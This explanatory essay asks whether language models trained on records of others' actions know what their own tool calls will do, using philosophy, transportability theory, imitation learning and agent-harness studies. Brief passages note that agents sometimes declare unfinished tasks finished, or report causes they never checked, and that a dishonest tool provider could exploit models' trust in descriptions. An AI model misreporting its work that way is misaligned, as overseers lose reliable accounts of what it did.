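# Whether a language model that has read what others' actions do knows what its own actions will do

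## Why knowing what other people's actions do may not tell a model what its own will do

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might follow the words it is given. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and much of it records what people did and what happened as a result. For example, by the end of its training a model has read thousands of accounts of people restarting a web server, the program that sends out a website's pages. These accounts appear in manuals, forum threads and engineers' reports on failures. In some, the administrator types a command and the server stops, then comes back a second later with its new settings. In others, it stays down because of a stray bracket in the settings file.

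Now suppose a company asks the same model to restart the company's server. The model does this through a tool, which is anything it can act through, such as a browser, a mail program or, in this case, a command line. The model writes a request to use the tool, and the software around the model, called a harness, passes the request to some machine and returns the result as more text. A model that works in steps like this and sees the results is called an agent.

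Everything the model has read about restarts comes from third-person records, which are texts that report someone else's action and its outcome. None of those people worked through this harness. The harness may run commands under an account that isn't allowed to restart anything, or inside an isolated copy of the system, where a restart succeeds but doesn't affect the public website. So a model can know a great deal about restarting servers and still be wrong about what its own request will do. The size of this gap matters for safety because a sceptic can use it to argue that models that learn from text will never be dangerous agents.

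### Observing and intervening

Part of the difficulty is much older than language models. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring one. The philosopher James Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses this case to separate observing from intervening. Atmospheric pressure drives both the barometer reading (B) and the storm (S), while the reading has no effect on the storm. Someone who only watches will find that B and S go together. Someone who sets the reading by a random device, with no connection to the weather, will find that the correlation disappears. Writing do(B = low) for setting the barometer low, as opposed to finding it low, the two situations look like this:

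P(S | B = low) > P(S | B = high)

P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S | do(B = high))

Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on X with respect to Y changes X so that any change in Y can come about only through X, and it stops X from depending on whatever normally controls it. The definition doesn't mention people, so a natural event can count as an intervention. A deliberate human act can fail to count, as in Woodward's example of a badly run drug trial in which the experimenter unknowingly lets the patients' health influence who gets the drug. The experimenter chooses freely, but the choice isn't an intervention because health also affects recovery independently of the drug.

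Accounts of server restarts fall between the barometer and the random device. An administrator who restarts a server intervenes in the system, so a reader can learn more from the record than from a bare correlation. But administrators have reasons for restarting servers. Often they have already worked out what was wrong, and that knowledge also affects whether the site recovers.

### Knowing which one is oneself

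Even a record that was perfect in this respect would describe somebody else's intervention. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap of the counter because Perry himself was the shopper. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so he kept looking for that person. He stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

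Perry argues that no other description can replace that "I". The belief that John Perry is making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief again requires an "I". He calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs", and imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could mark the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. Self-locating knowledge, similarly, is knowing which thing in the world is oneself and what one's own situation is.

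David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case of this, in which two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and more facts about the world can't help because they already know them all. According to Lewis, each god lacks the ability to correctly ascribe to himself a property such as living on the tallest mountain.

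Suppose two copies of one model run on separate machines, one that serves the public and one that engineers keep for tests, and each copy has the complete documentation of both machines. Each copy can explain what a restart would do on either machine, but the documentation doesn't tell it which machine it is on, so it can't tell from the documentation whether its own next request will cut off paying customers.

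A model could probably learn which machine it is on by running one command that prints the machine's name, and Lewis's account allows for this. He borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Reading alone can't guarantee that Lingens learns who or where he is. He can learn both by combining what he reads with what he sees, once this convinces him that exactly one person is in his perceptual situation and that this person is Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. For an agent, the equivalent of looking around is reading what the harness gives it, such as instructions, a list of tools, or the output of a first command. Philosophers still argue over how special words like "I" are, and *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) defends the claim in the sense Perry originally meant.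 Whatever the right theory of belief is, two copies of a model with identical documentation need some further input before they can act differently.

### Three grades of causal understanding

Learning from what others do takes more than knowing the effects of one's own actions. Woodward distinguishes three grades of causal understanding. An egocentric learner grasps only that its own manipulations have regular effects. If it sees another creature do X and Y follows, it may not take this as evidence that Y would follow if it did X itself. A learner with an agent causal viewpoint grasps that the relationship it exploits in its own actions also holds when others act. A learner with a fully causal viewpoint grasps that the same relationship also holds in nature when nobody is acting. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (2024), the psychologists Mariel Goddu and Gopnik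 make a closely related distinction between first-personal, third-personal and impersonal understanding.

| Woodward's grade | Nearest term in Goddu and Gopnik | In the fruit tree | At the web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | First-personal | If I shake the branch, fruit falls | If I send this request, the server restarts |
| Agent causal | Third-personal | If someone else shakes it, fruit falls | If an administrator runs this command, the server restarts |
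| Fully causal | Impersonal | If the wind shakes it, fruit falls | If the server restarts for any reason, it reads its settings again |

Some researchers think children first learn about cause and effect through their own actions. In *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018) give a baby kicking its foot as a typical case, in which the baby learns how its motor commands connect with its body's movements. Goddu and Gopnik argue that earlier forms of causal understanding, in childhood and in evolution, rest on actual actions and their outcomes. They acknowledge exceptions, such as an infant's ability to track moving objects, which doesn't depend on the infant's own actions but works only in narrow settings.

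A young child can learn to predict an event by watching it and still not expect their own actions to cause it. *Mind the Gap* (Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which a block slid across a stage and touched a base, and a toy aeroplane wired to the base began to spin. Two-year-olds and children of nearly four learned equally well to look at the plane when the block arrived. Asked to make the plane go, almost all the older children pushed the block to the base and looked at the plane. None of the two-year-olds pushed it unprompted, and when an adult prompted them, they pushed it without looking up for the result. They did better if a person had originally moved the block, or if the experimenter had said that the block could make the toy go. Muentener and colleagues then measured how long toddlers looked at possible and impossible versions of the event,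 and the results suggest that without such cues the toddlers didn't represent it as causal at all.

A language model starts from the other end of the table. Its reading supplies the two lower rows in bulk before it has acted on anything. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats a training corpus as the output of many agents, each of whom has beliefs and desires, forms an intention and writes something. The model sees only the writing, and to predict it well, it has to infer something about the writer. In a toy demonstration, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents by three types of author who held different beliefs, without labelling which type wrote which document. Five statements into a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Yet the network as a whole was not an author of any one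 type. A model of this kind can represent many people who act, but none of them is the system that will send the request to restart the server.

A model that has only read about others' actions doesn't strictly fit any grade in Woodward's scheme. Woodward defines the higher grades by the learner's grasp that the same relationship it exploits in its own interventions also holds elsewhere, and this model has made no interventions. It has the knowledge that the higher grades add, but not the knowledge of its own interventions that they build on.

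His remarks on imitation help show what is missing. A young animal differs in size and strength from the adult it copies, so copying the exact movements won't work. It has to find its own way to produce the intermediate result, a shaking branch, but the link from shaking branch to falling fruit is the same for every animal. In the server case, the intermediate result is the restart. A restart loads the new settings no matter who triggers it, and thousands of forum posts are good evidence for that. The posts are much less direct evidence of whether this particular request, sent through this harness under this account, produces a restart.

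### What the model may or may not know

"Does the model know what its actions do?" therefore runs together questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Part of knowing what an action will do is knowing how the surroundings will respond to it. For example, if the server does restart, a model would need to predict whether visitors will see an error page, whether other programs that depend on the server will fail, and whether the new settings will load. Researchers use the term world model for whatever lets a system predict the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Records of other people's actions should help most with this part, and an evaluator can test it by asking the model to predict the result before the harness returns it.

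A model also needs to know which actions it can perform, and it can't learn this just by knowing more about servers. It might explain a restart correctly and then promise one that its account doesn't have permission to carry out. Or, having read about chatbots that have no tools, it might tell the user that it can't access the server when it has a tool for doing so.

A model's reading can also hardly include accurate figures for the model's own speed and reliability, because most of it was written before the model existed. When an administrator writes that a fix took ten minutes, that is how long it took a person. An agent might take twenty seconds, or might spend an hour repeating steps that don't work. It might also make mistakes that people rarely make, at a rate nobody had measured when the text was written. An agent that has to finish a restart inside a short maintenance window needs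 to know its own speed and reliability, but the figures it would most naturally take from its reading describe someone else's work.

### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions in hand, the argument against dangerous text-trained agents can stand as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn from records of other people's acts.
2. Such records do not reveal what the model's own acts do.
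3. To be a dangerous agent, a system must know what its own acts do.

Therefore, language models cannot become dangerous agents.

"Dangerous" here must mean able to carry out a harmful plan over many steps. An agent that restarts the wrong server does damage because it doesn't know what its request will do, so the argument does not rule out accidents. The claim that records "do not reveal" what the model's own acts do can also be read in two ways. The weak reading is that records alone are never enough to tell the model what its acts do, and Perry and Lewis give good reason to believe that. The conclusion requires a much stronger reading, that the model remains ignorant even when it can combine what it has read with what the harness shows it. Lingens is a counterexample to the general form of that stronger claim, because he gets out of his predicament by combining reading with looking.

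Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, supports the first two premises most bluntly. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, about whether language models are a dead end. Sutton was talking about intelligence and how to get it, and the sceptic adds the step from there to safety.

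Sutton argues that people have models of the world, and that mimicking people, as a language model does, is different from having such a model. A language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Its training data shows what people did in given situations, whereas experience means doing things and seeing what follows. His deeper objection is that a language model in use makes no prediction in a substantive sense, because an unexpected event won't change it. A learner that predicts the result of its own act can compare the prediction with the result and adjust. He adds that the world is too big for anyone to put all of it into a model in advance. New employees become useful by learning the peculiarities of their own clients and company, such as the odd account permissions on the company's server.

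Patel answered that a system could hardly emulate trillions of words without building a world model, and that models do adjust within a session. For example, a model will drop a failing approach partway through a maths problem and start again. Sutton was not persuaded, but Patel's point has some force for agents, because an agent whose restart fails gets the error message back and can try something else in the next step. Sutton can still reply that the underlying network doesn't change, so the agent may lose what it learned when the session ends.

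He is less convincing when he says that the next token (the next piece of text to predict) is what the model should say, never how the world will respond. Much technical writing records how the world responded. When a forum post reproduces a command-line session, the text after the command is the machine's response. During training, the model has to predict that response and is adjusted when it gets it wrong, so its prediction of an outcome is checked against what happened, although the command was someone else's.

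### What text contains, and what it leaves out

The main reply to Sutton is that text is full of actions and their outcomes, and of explicit statements about what interventions do. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on choosing experiments with the help of language models, gives the example of a textbook passage on a chain of coupled oscillators, with sentences such as "an intervention on the middle oscillator decouples the endpoints". People who understood the causal structure wrote these sentences, so a model that absorbs many of them picks up patterns that follow those in the world, even though it has done no experiments. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes a similar argument about people, that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as a demonstration or direct experience. The toddlers with the toy aeroplane are an example, since a few words about what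 the block could do were enough to change what they expected.

Some sceptics accept that a model has read what other people's actions do, but deny that this tells it much about its own. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Willig and colleagues that language models merely recite the causal knowledge in their data, so we should not expect that knowledge to generalise. Whether a model can do more than recite is a question for experiments. But even recitation would be enough for much ordinary server administration, where hundreds of people have often had the same problem before.

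The reply is a good answer to the claim that text can't teach how the world responds to an act, but it is much weaker support for the idea that a model knows which acts are open to it, or how quickly and reliably it performs them. An exchange about hunting seals shows the difference. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, and that each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, and called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Imitation may matter more than "small" suggests, but it does build on what the learner already knows about himself. An apprentice hunter has used his arms since birth and knows roughly how far he can throw before he learns from his elders. Similarly, a model can learn from the textbook sentence about oscillators what happens once somebody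 holds the middle one still, but not whether the model itself has any means of holding it.

Models no longer learn only from records of other people's acts. Lampinen and colleagues already noted in 2023 that developers often fine-tune language models in active settings, for example by having people rate their answers, though the vast majority of learning still took place during the passive phase of reading. Current agents also learn by acting. In training, the model calls tools, sees the results and receives a score for the outcome. These cases of own interaction, in which the model itself acted and saw what followed, fill the top row of the table, which reading leaves empty. The sceptic's question still applies, because a model may have restarted thousands of practice servers in training without ever having touched the company's. Its own past results then need the same scrutiny as the administrators'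 forum posts, because they too come from other machines, under other permissions.

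## Deciding whether a recorded result applies to the model's own tools

Whether a result comes from an administrator's forum post or the model's own run on a practice server, the model has to decide if it also holds on the machine it is using now. Medical researchers face the same question when they apply a drug trial's results to patients who weren't in the trial. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) worked out when it is justified to use a result from one setting to predict the result in another, which they call transporting the result.

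Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers usually list "threats", or reasons a finding might not carry over, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would. The sceptic's second premise, that records of other people's acts don't reveal what the model's own acts do, is one such threat. The model is not one of the recorded people, but a difference between two settings matters only if it changes the outcome. The theory of transport is a way to work out which differences do.

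### Listing the differences and reweighting

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in every age group Z. Someone wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the Los Angeles results need only a new average, which weights each age group by its share of New York's population:

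P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the trial setting and P* for those in the target setting, and the sum runs over the age groups. The only data needed from New York is its age distribution, so nobody needs to repeat the trial there.

To decide whether the formula applies, the analyst draws a selection diagram. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The analyst then adds a marker, S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. For the two cities, S points only to age. Leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome is a substantive assumption that nothing apart from age makes New Yorkers respond differently.

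The formula holds if the analyst can observe the characteristics in Z and the treatment doesn't affect them, and if Z and X together block every path from S to Y once the analyst deletes the arrows into X. This means that among people with the same Z who get the same treatment, knowing their city must not help predict the outcome. A difference between the cities that affects only who seeks the treatment therefore doesn't invalidate the formula. Characteristics that the treatment changes, such as blood pressure measured afterwards, need a different formula.

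In the web server example, X is the request for a restart, Y is whether the restart succeeds, and Z is whether the account has administrator rights. Suppose that a restart succeeds 95% of the time with these rights and 5% without them, and that the administrators' reasons for restarting don't distort these rates. Suppose also that 90% of the people in the record had the rights, while the model has them in 10% of its deployments.

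| | Share with rights | Share without | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the record | 90% | 10% | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% |
| The model's deployments | 10% | 90% | 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% |

Anyone who applied the 86% to the model would be badly wrong, even if every post in the record was accurate. The 14% is the right figure for a developer who wants to know how often the model will succeed across all its deployments. But the rate within any one deployment is either 95% or 5%. A model that can read its own permissions, which often takes a single command, can use them to pick the right rate from the record without trying a restart. Like Lingens in the library, it combines what it has read with one observation about its own situation.

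### Where the procedure fails

The analyst has to know where the two settings might differ, and data alone can't settle this. Pearl and Bareinboim show why with a second version of their example, in which neither city has recorded age. Both have recorded language proficiency, which correlates with age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities, and the data fit two explanations. New Yorkers may be older, in which case their response to the treatment may also differ. Or they may be the same age but have learned the language earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies as it stands and reweighting would introduce an error.

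Job titles could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose the forum posts don't mention permissions but do show whether the writer was an administrator. If 98% of administrators had the permissions, their recorded success rate is 93%. Developers often begin a model's instructions with a role, such as "You are a system administrator". A model that reweights by title will then expect to succeed 93% of the time, while its actual rate across deployments is still 14%.

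If an analyst suspects that the two settings differ everywhere and draws an arrow from S to every variable, the diagram no longer assumes that they share any mechanism, so the record is useless. The strong reading of the sceptic's premise comes close to this. To defend it, the sceptic would need some reason to think that servers respond differently to a model's commands even when the permissions, the software and the command are the same.

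The method can also fail when the record has no comparable cases. The formula needs a success rate for every value of Z that occurs in the target setting. If the model works inside an isolated copy of the system and nobody in the record did, that rate is missing and no reweighting can produce it. People who lack the rights may also seldom write up failed attempts, so the 5% might rest on a handful of posts. The agent then has to try some things for itself. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies selection diagrams to an agent that acts in one environment, has data from others, and aims to lose as little reward as possible while it learns. Such an agent doesn't have to find out by trial what transports from the other environments.

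The formula also assumes that x is the same action in both settings. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) states that, in the standard theory, the two settings share their variables, their causal diagram and the meaning of an intervention, and differ only in the mechanisms or background conditions of certain known variables. When an administrator types a restart command, one program stops and starts again. A tool called "restart_server" might do the same, or it might replace the whole virtual machine or send a colleague a request for approval. Knowing the model's permissions wouldn't correct a prediction that treats the command and the tool call as one action. An analyst can use Pearl and Bareinboim's theory to predict the effect of one version of a treatment from trials of another, but first has to know that there are two versions.

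### Finding the matching action

Researchers who study imitation call this difficulty the correspondence problem. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn explain that an imitator, whose body may be quite different from the demonstrator's, has to find actions of its own that take it through corresponding states. Dolphins imitating human trainers, for example, wiggled their pectoral fins when a trainer waved her forearms and raised their tails when she raised her legs. Woodward's young animal faces a mild form of the same problem, because it has to find its own way of shaking the branch.

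Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two sets of pairs. One set, Φ, pairs states of the first agent with states of the second, and the other, Ψ, pairs their sequences of actions. Writing us for the state that an agent reaches from state u by the actions s, the two sets have to satisfy this condition:

if (u, v) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (us, vt) ∈ Φ

The definition requires corresponding actions that start from corresponding states to end in corresponding states. It covers software as well as animals and robots, and it allows one action to correspond to a sequence of actions. For example, an administrator might type one command where an agent has to request approval, wait, and then call a tool. Some actions may have no counterpart.

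Whether two actions match also depends on what one compares. Rebooting the whole machine is a good imitation of restarting the web server if only the end result counts, since the new settings load either way, but a poor one if the intermediate states count, because a reboot interrupts every other program.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied the problem with chess pieces on an otherwise empty board. A queen made random moves, and a bishop or a knight starting from the same square tried to follow it. A bishop can copy the queen's diagonal moves exactly but can never reach a square of the other colour. A knight can reach any square, though often only by a detour. An agent whose command line lets it read files but not change anything is limited like the bishop. It can follow an administrator's diagnosis step by step, but no sequence of its own commands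 can perform a restart.

### Early attempts to act on plans from text

This problem arose in 2022 when researchers asked language models to plan for simulated people and real robots. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which a character can perform 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". They asked each model to write plans for 88 tasks, giving it the name of each task, such as "make breakfast", and one worked example of a different task. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete the task. The simulator separately checked whether the character could carry out the plan, which required actions and objects the simulator recognised, in a possible order. For example, the character must open a fridge before taking milk from it.

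The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, wrote plans that the judges called correct 78% of the time, but the character in the simulator could execute only 8% of the plans. Plans by people scored 70% for correctness, although those people had worked in an editor that restricted what they could express. Much of the models' failure came from writing steps that didn't match the simulator's commands. For example, a model might write "open TV" where the simulator expected "switch on", or pack several actions into one step. Some smaller models wrote executable plans more often, but mostly by repeating the example they had seen.

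Huang and colleagues then listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed. Whenever the planner proposed a step, a second language model replaced it with the allowed step closest in meaning, and the planner continued from there. With this correction, the share of executable plans rose from 18% to 79% for Codex, a model trained on code, and from 8% to 73% for GPT-3. Correctness fell by 10 and 12 percentage points respectively, partly because some necessary actions didn't exist in the simulator. So an outside list could fix most of what stopped the plans, without further training of the planner. But the planner never saw the state of the house, so the list couldn't fix problems that depended on where things were.

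Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, added that missing information for a robot in an office kitchen. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if there isn't one or the robot can't use it. Their system, SayCan, gave every skill the robot had a score made of two parts:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step | the instruction) × P(the robot completes the skill | its current situation)

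The language model supplied the first probability. The second came from value functions, which estimate the chance of success and were trained by reinforcement learning on attempts that people had rated as successes or failures. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, then repeated the calculation for the next step.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Its value functions, learned from the robot's training, estimate which actions are possible in that kitchen. Without them, SayCan relied on what its language model had learned from text about which actions are useful in a kitchen, and the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings.

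The robot's training also had to carry over to a new setting. The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen, and when Ahn and colleagues moved it to a real one, the share of correct plans fell by only 3 points, to 81%, while the share of completed tasks fell by 14 points, to 60%. A robot that has learned from its own attempts that it can usually pick up a sponge has learned this under particular conditions, just as a forum poster has.

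### How current agents learn which actions they have

GPT-3 had to guess which actions the household simulator would accept. A current agent usually gets a list of its tools from the harness before it starts. Many harnesses build this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Under the protocol's specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the harness requests the list from a program, which returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The program may return only the tools that the caller is authorised to use. In that case the list gives the value of Z needed in the restart example, since a model without permission to restart might not see a restart tool.

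Descriptions can hold much more than this. In the coding agents of *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), they include how to use the tool, how it behaves when something goes wrong, and its side effects. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the practice to robots. Because a physical skill succeeds only some of the time, its description states the conditions it needs, which gives the model in words some of the information SayCan got from a value function. According to the paper, the definition is all the model knows about a tool before the first call. This is slightly exaggerated, since a model has often read about similar tools, but it is nearly true of what is specific to that tool.

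Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, including any special formats and terms they might otherwise leave unstated. Sutton's example of what no model could know in advance was the kind of thing new employees have to learn about their company. Some of this is easy to write down. For example, Anthropic's engineers noticed that its model Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which skewed the results, and they fixed this by improving the search tool's description.

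A description is still someone else's account of the tool, and it can be wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools under the protocol. Descriptions gave wrong meanings for inputs in 3,449 of them and left out what the tools return in 3,093. The model can't check a description against the code, because it sees only the tool's name, description and input format. Models also tend to favor well-written descriptions. When several servers offered equivalent tools, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A dishonest provider could exploit this preference, and the MCP specification requires harnesses to treat a provider's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they come from a trusted provider.

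A model also can't always see every tool definition. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool definitions and results can fill more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads the user's request, so a harness with a large library can't sensibly load everything at the start. An agent may then not know it has a tool until it searches for one.

An agent may fail to use a tool it has been told about. *CodeCompass* (2026) describes 88 trials in which the instructions told an agent to consult a tool about a program's architecture before editing any file. The agent never called the tool in 58% of them. Its average score was 99.5% when it used the tool and 80.2% when it didn't. Because the agent decided when to use the tool, the gap may partly reflect differences between the tasks where it did and those where it didn't.

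*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) added tools to agents that otherwise worked by looking at the screen and clicking, and held everything fixed except the underlying model. The tools improved the results of a model that reasons in text before it acts and worsened those of one that doesn't. The model without reasoning ignored the spreadsheet tools, made 97 calls to tools that didn't exist, all within two tasks, and more often declared a task finished when it wasn't. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that tools raised accuracy overall but helped less on very complex tasks that required combining several tools. A correct list of actions is therefore much more useful to some models than to others.

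An evaluator can't assume that an agent will use only the tools it was given. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with an ordinary command line on one software task, across seven harnesses and five models. Only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. Each interface failed in three of 19 runs in the main comparison, so the command line was no more reliable than the tools built for models, even though people have written about the command line for decades. The study covered only a service that already has a mature command-line program.

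Someone can try to improve a poor tool description without running the tool. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a model on one set of tools to write better descriptions of tools it has never seen used, and agents then use those tools better. This again applies knowledge of tools in general to a particular tool, and it can't recover a local fact that nobody wrote down. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) therefore tests whether agents can learn how badly documented tools behave by using them.

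Error messages are the simplest way for a model to learn about its own tools. The MCP specification recommends that the harness pass on errors from a failed call so that the model can correct itself. If the error mentions missing administrator rights, the model can learn from one failed call that it lacks them. The model can lose this information later if the harness removes old results. To save space, some configurations in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* replace older tool results with a note of their length, and only some of these let the agent retrieve the originals.

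A call that returns no error is harder to interpret. *Screenshots or Tools?* distinguishes between running without an error and doing what the task required. For example, an agent's restart can succeed in an isolated copy of the company's system but change nothing on the public website, and the agent has to look at the website to find that out.

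## Correcting for what the recorded people knew and the model does not

The reweighted success rates for restarts depended on the assumption that the administrators' reasons for restarting didn't distort those rates. But an administrator usually reads the server's log first. He restarts the program if the log shows that it has frozen, and corrects the settings file if the log shows a stray bracket there. If each remedy works only for its own fault, nearly every recorded restart or correction brings the site back, because the administrators chose the remedy that fitted the fault.

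A forum post that reports only that an administrator restarted the server and it recovered leaves out what the administrator saw in the log. What the administrator saw is a hidden variable, a fact that influenced the choice but is missing from the record. It has the same effect as the patients' health in Woodward's badly run drug trial. A model that restarts the server without reading the log may not succeed as often as the administrators did, even with the same permissions on the same machine.

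### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the recordings don't include what the expert was told.

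Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box that someone opens and o for what is inside. The game is then:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

The model's predictions are sound as long as it only predicts the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there, because otherwise the expert would have opened box 2. It then predicts the prize with certainty and is always right.

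Now the model plays in the expert's place. It imitates the expert by drawing a box from its own prediction, so it picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1 and treats this choice exactly as it treated the expert's:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

P(o = prize | a = 1) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ | a = 1) = 1

The calculation for box 2 also gives 1. The model predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but it finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. More recordings of the expert wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could.

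The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't. The model therefore has to treat its choice as an intervention, which removes the factor P(a | θ) from the calculation:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

In general, once the model has acted and seen the outcome, the two ways of updating are:

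Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

A model can learn about the world from the outcome of an action, whether a recorded person or the model itself took it. When the model took the action, though, it can't learn anything from the fact that it chose it.

Applying the correction requires knowing what causes what. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, the model would be right to be certain that its box held the prize. Both situations occur in server administration. An agent that writes a new settings file can infer from that action what the file contains, but an agent that restarts a program can't infer from the restart that the program had frozen.

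### How the error grows over several actions

An agent takes many actions, and each one becomes part of the history from which it chooses the next. If θ stays fixed, and each action and outcome depends on the past only as the game's rules allow, the two updates after t rounds are:

Actions as evidence: P(θ | a_1…a_t, o_1…o_t) ∝ P(θ) Π_i P(a_i | θ) P(o_i | θ, a_i)

Actions as interventions: P(θ | do(a_1…a_t), o_1…o_t) ∝ P(θ) Π_i P(o_i | θ, a_i)

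The unwanted factor now enters once for every action. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm, but is a little careless, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that has learned from this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. After a single pull of its own, its probability for the arm it pulled becomes:

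| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

A failed pull should lower the model's confidence that the arm is the best one, and it does if the model treats the pull as an intervention. If the model treats the pull as evidence about which arm is best, its confidence rises from 20% to 33%. The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is best by six, while the failure only divides them by three.

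Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. The method that treats actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The method that treats them as interventions tried several arms in every run and then mostly pulled the best one. Six short runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar five-armed machine over 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials per setting. Under some settings the deluded learner picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it chose the right arm one time in five despite the feedback. Under others it matched the expert, and a slight change in how noisy the feedback was could switch it from one result to the other.

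Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching" and cite earlier reports of it in self-driving cars, which repeated their last steering, braking or accelerating action. They also found that the learner did better when the expert made more mistakes, because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence about the right arm. Similarly, *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) found that hidden variables matter more when the expert is nearly deterministic or when the environment responds very randomly.

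A language model's actions are the words it writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so once "Maxwell" is in the text, the model may treat the name as written by someone who knew, and go on to discuss Maxwell's other work. Similarly, an agent that restarts a server without reading the log might report that the program had frozen, because people who restart servers have usually found that the program froze.

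### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

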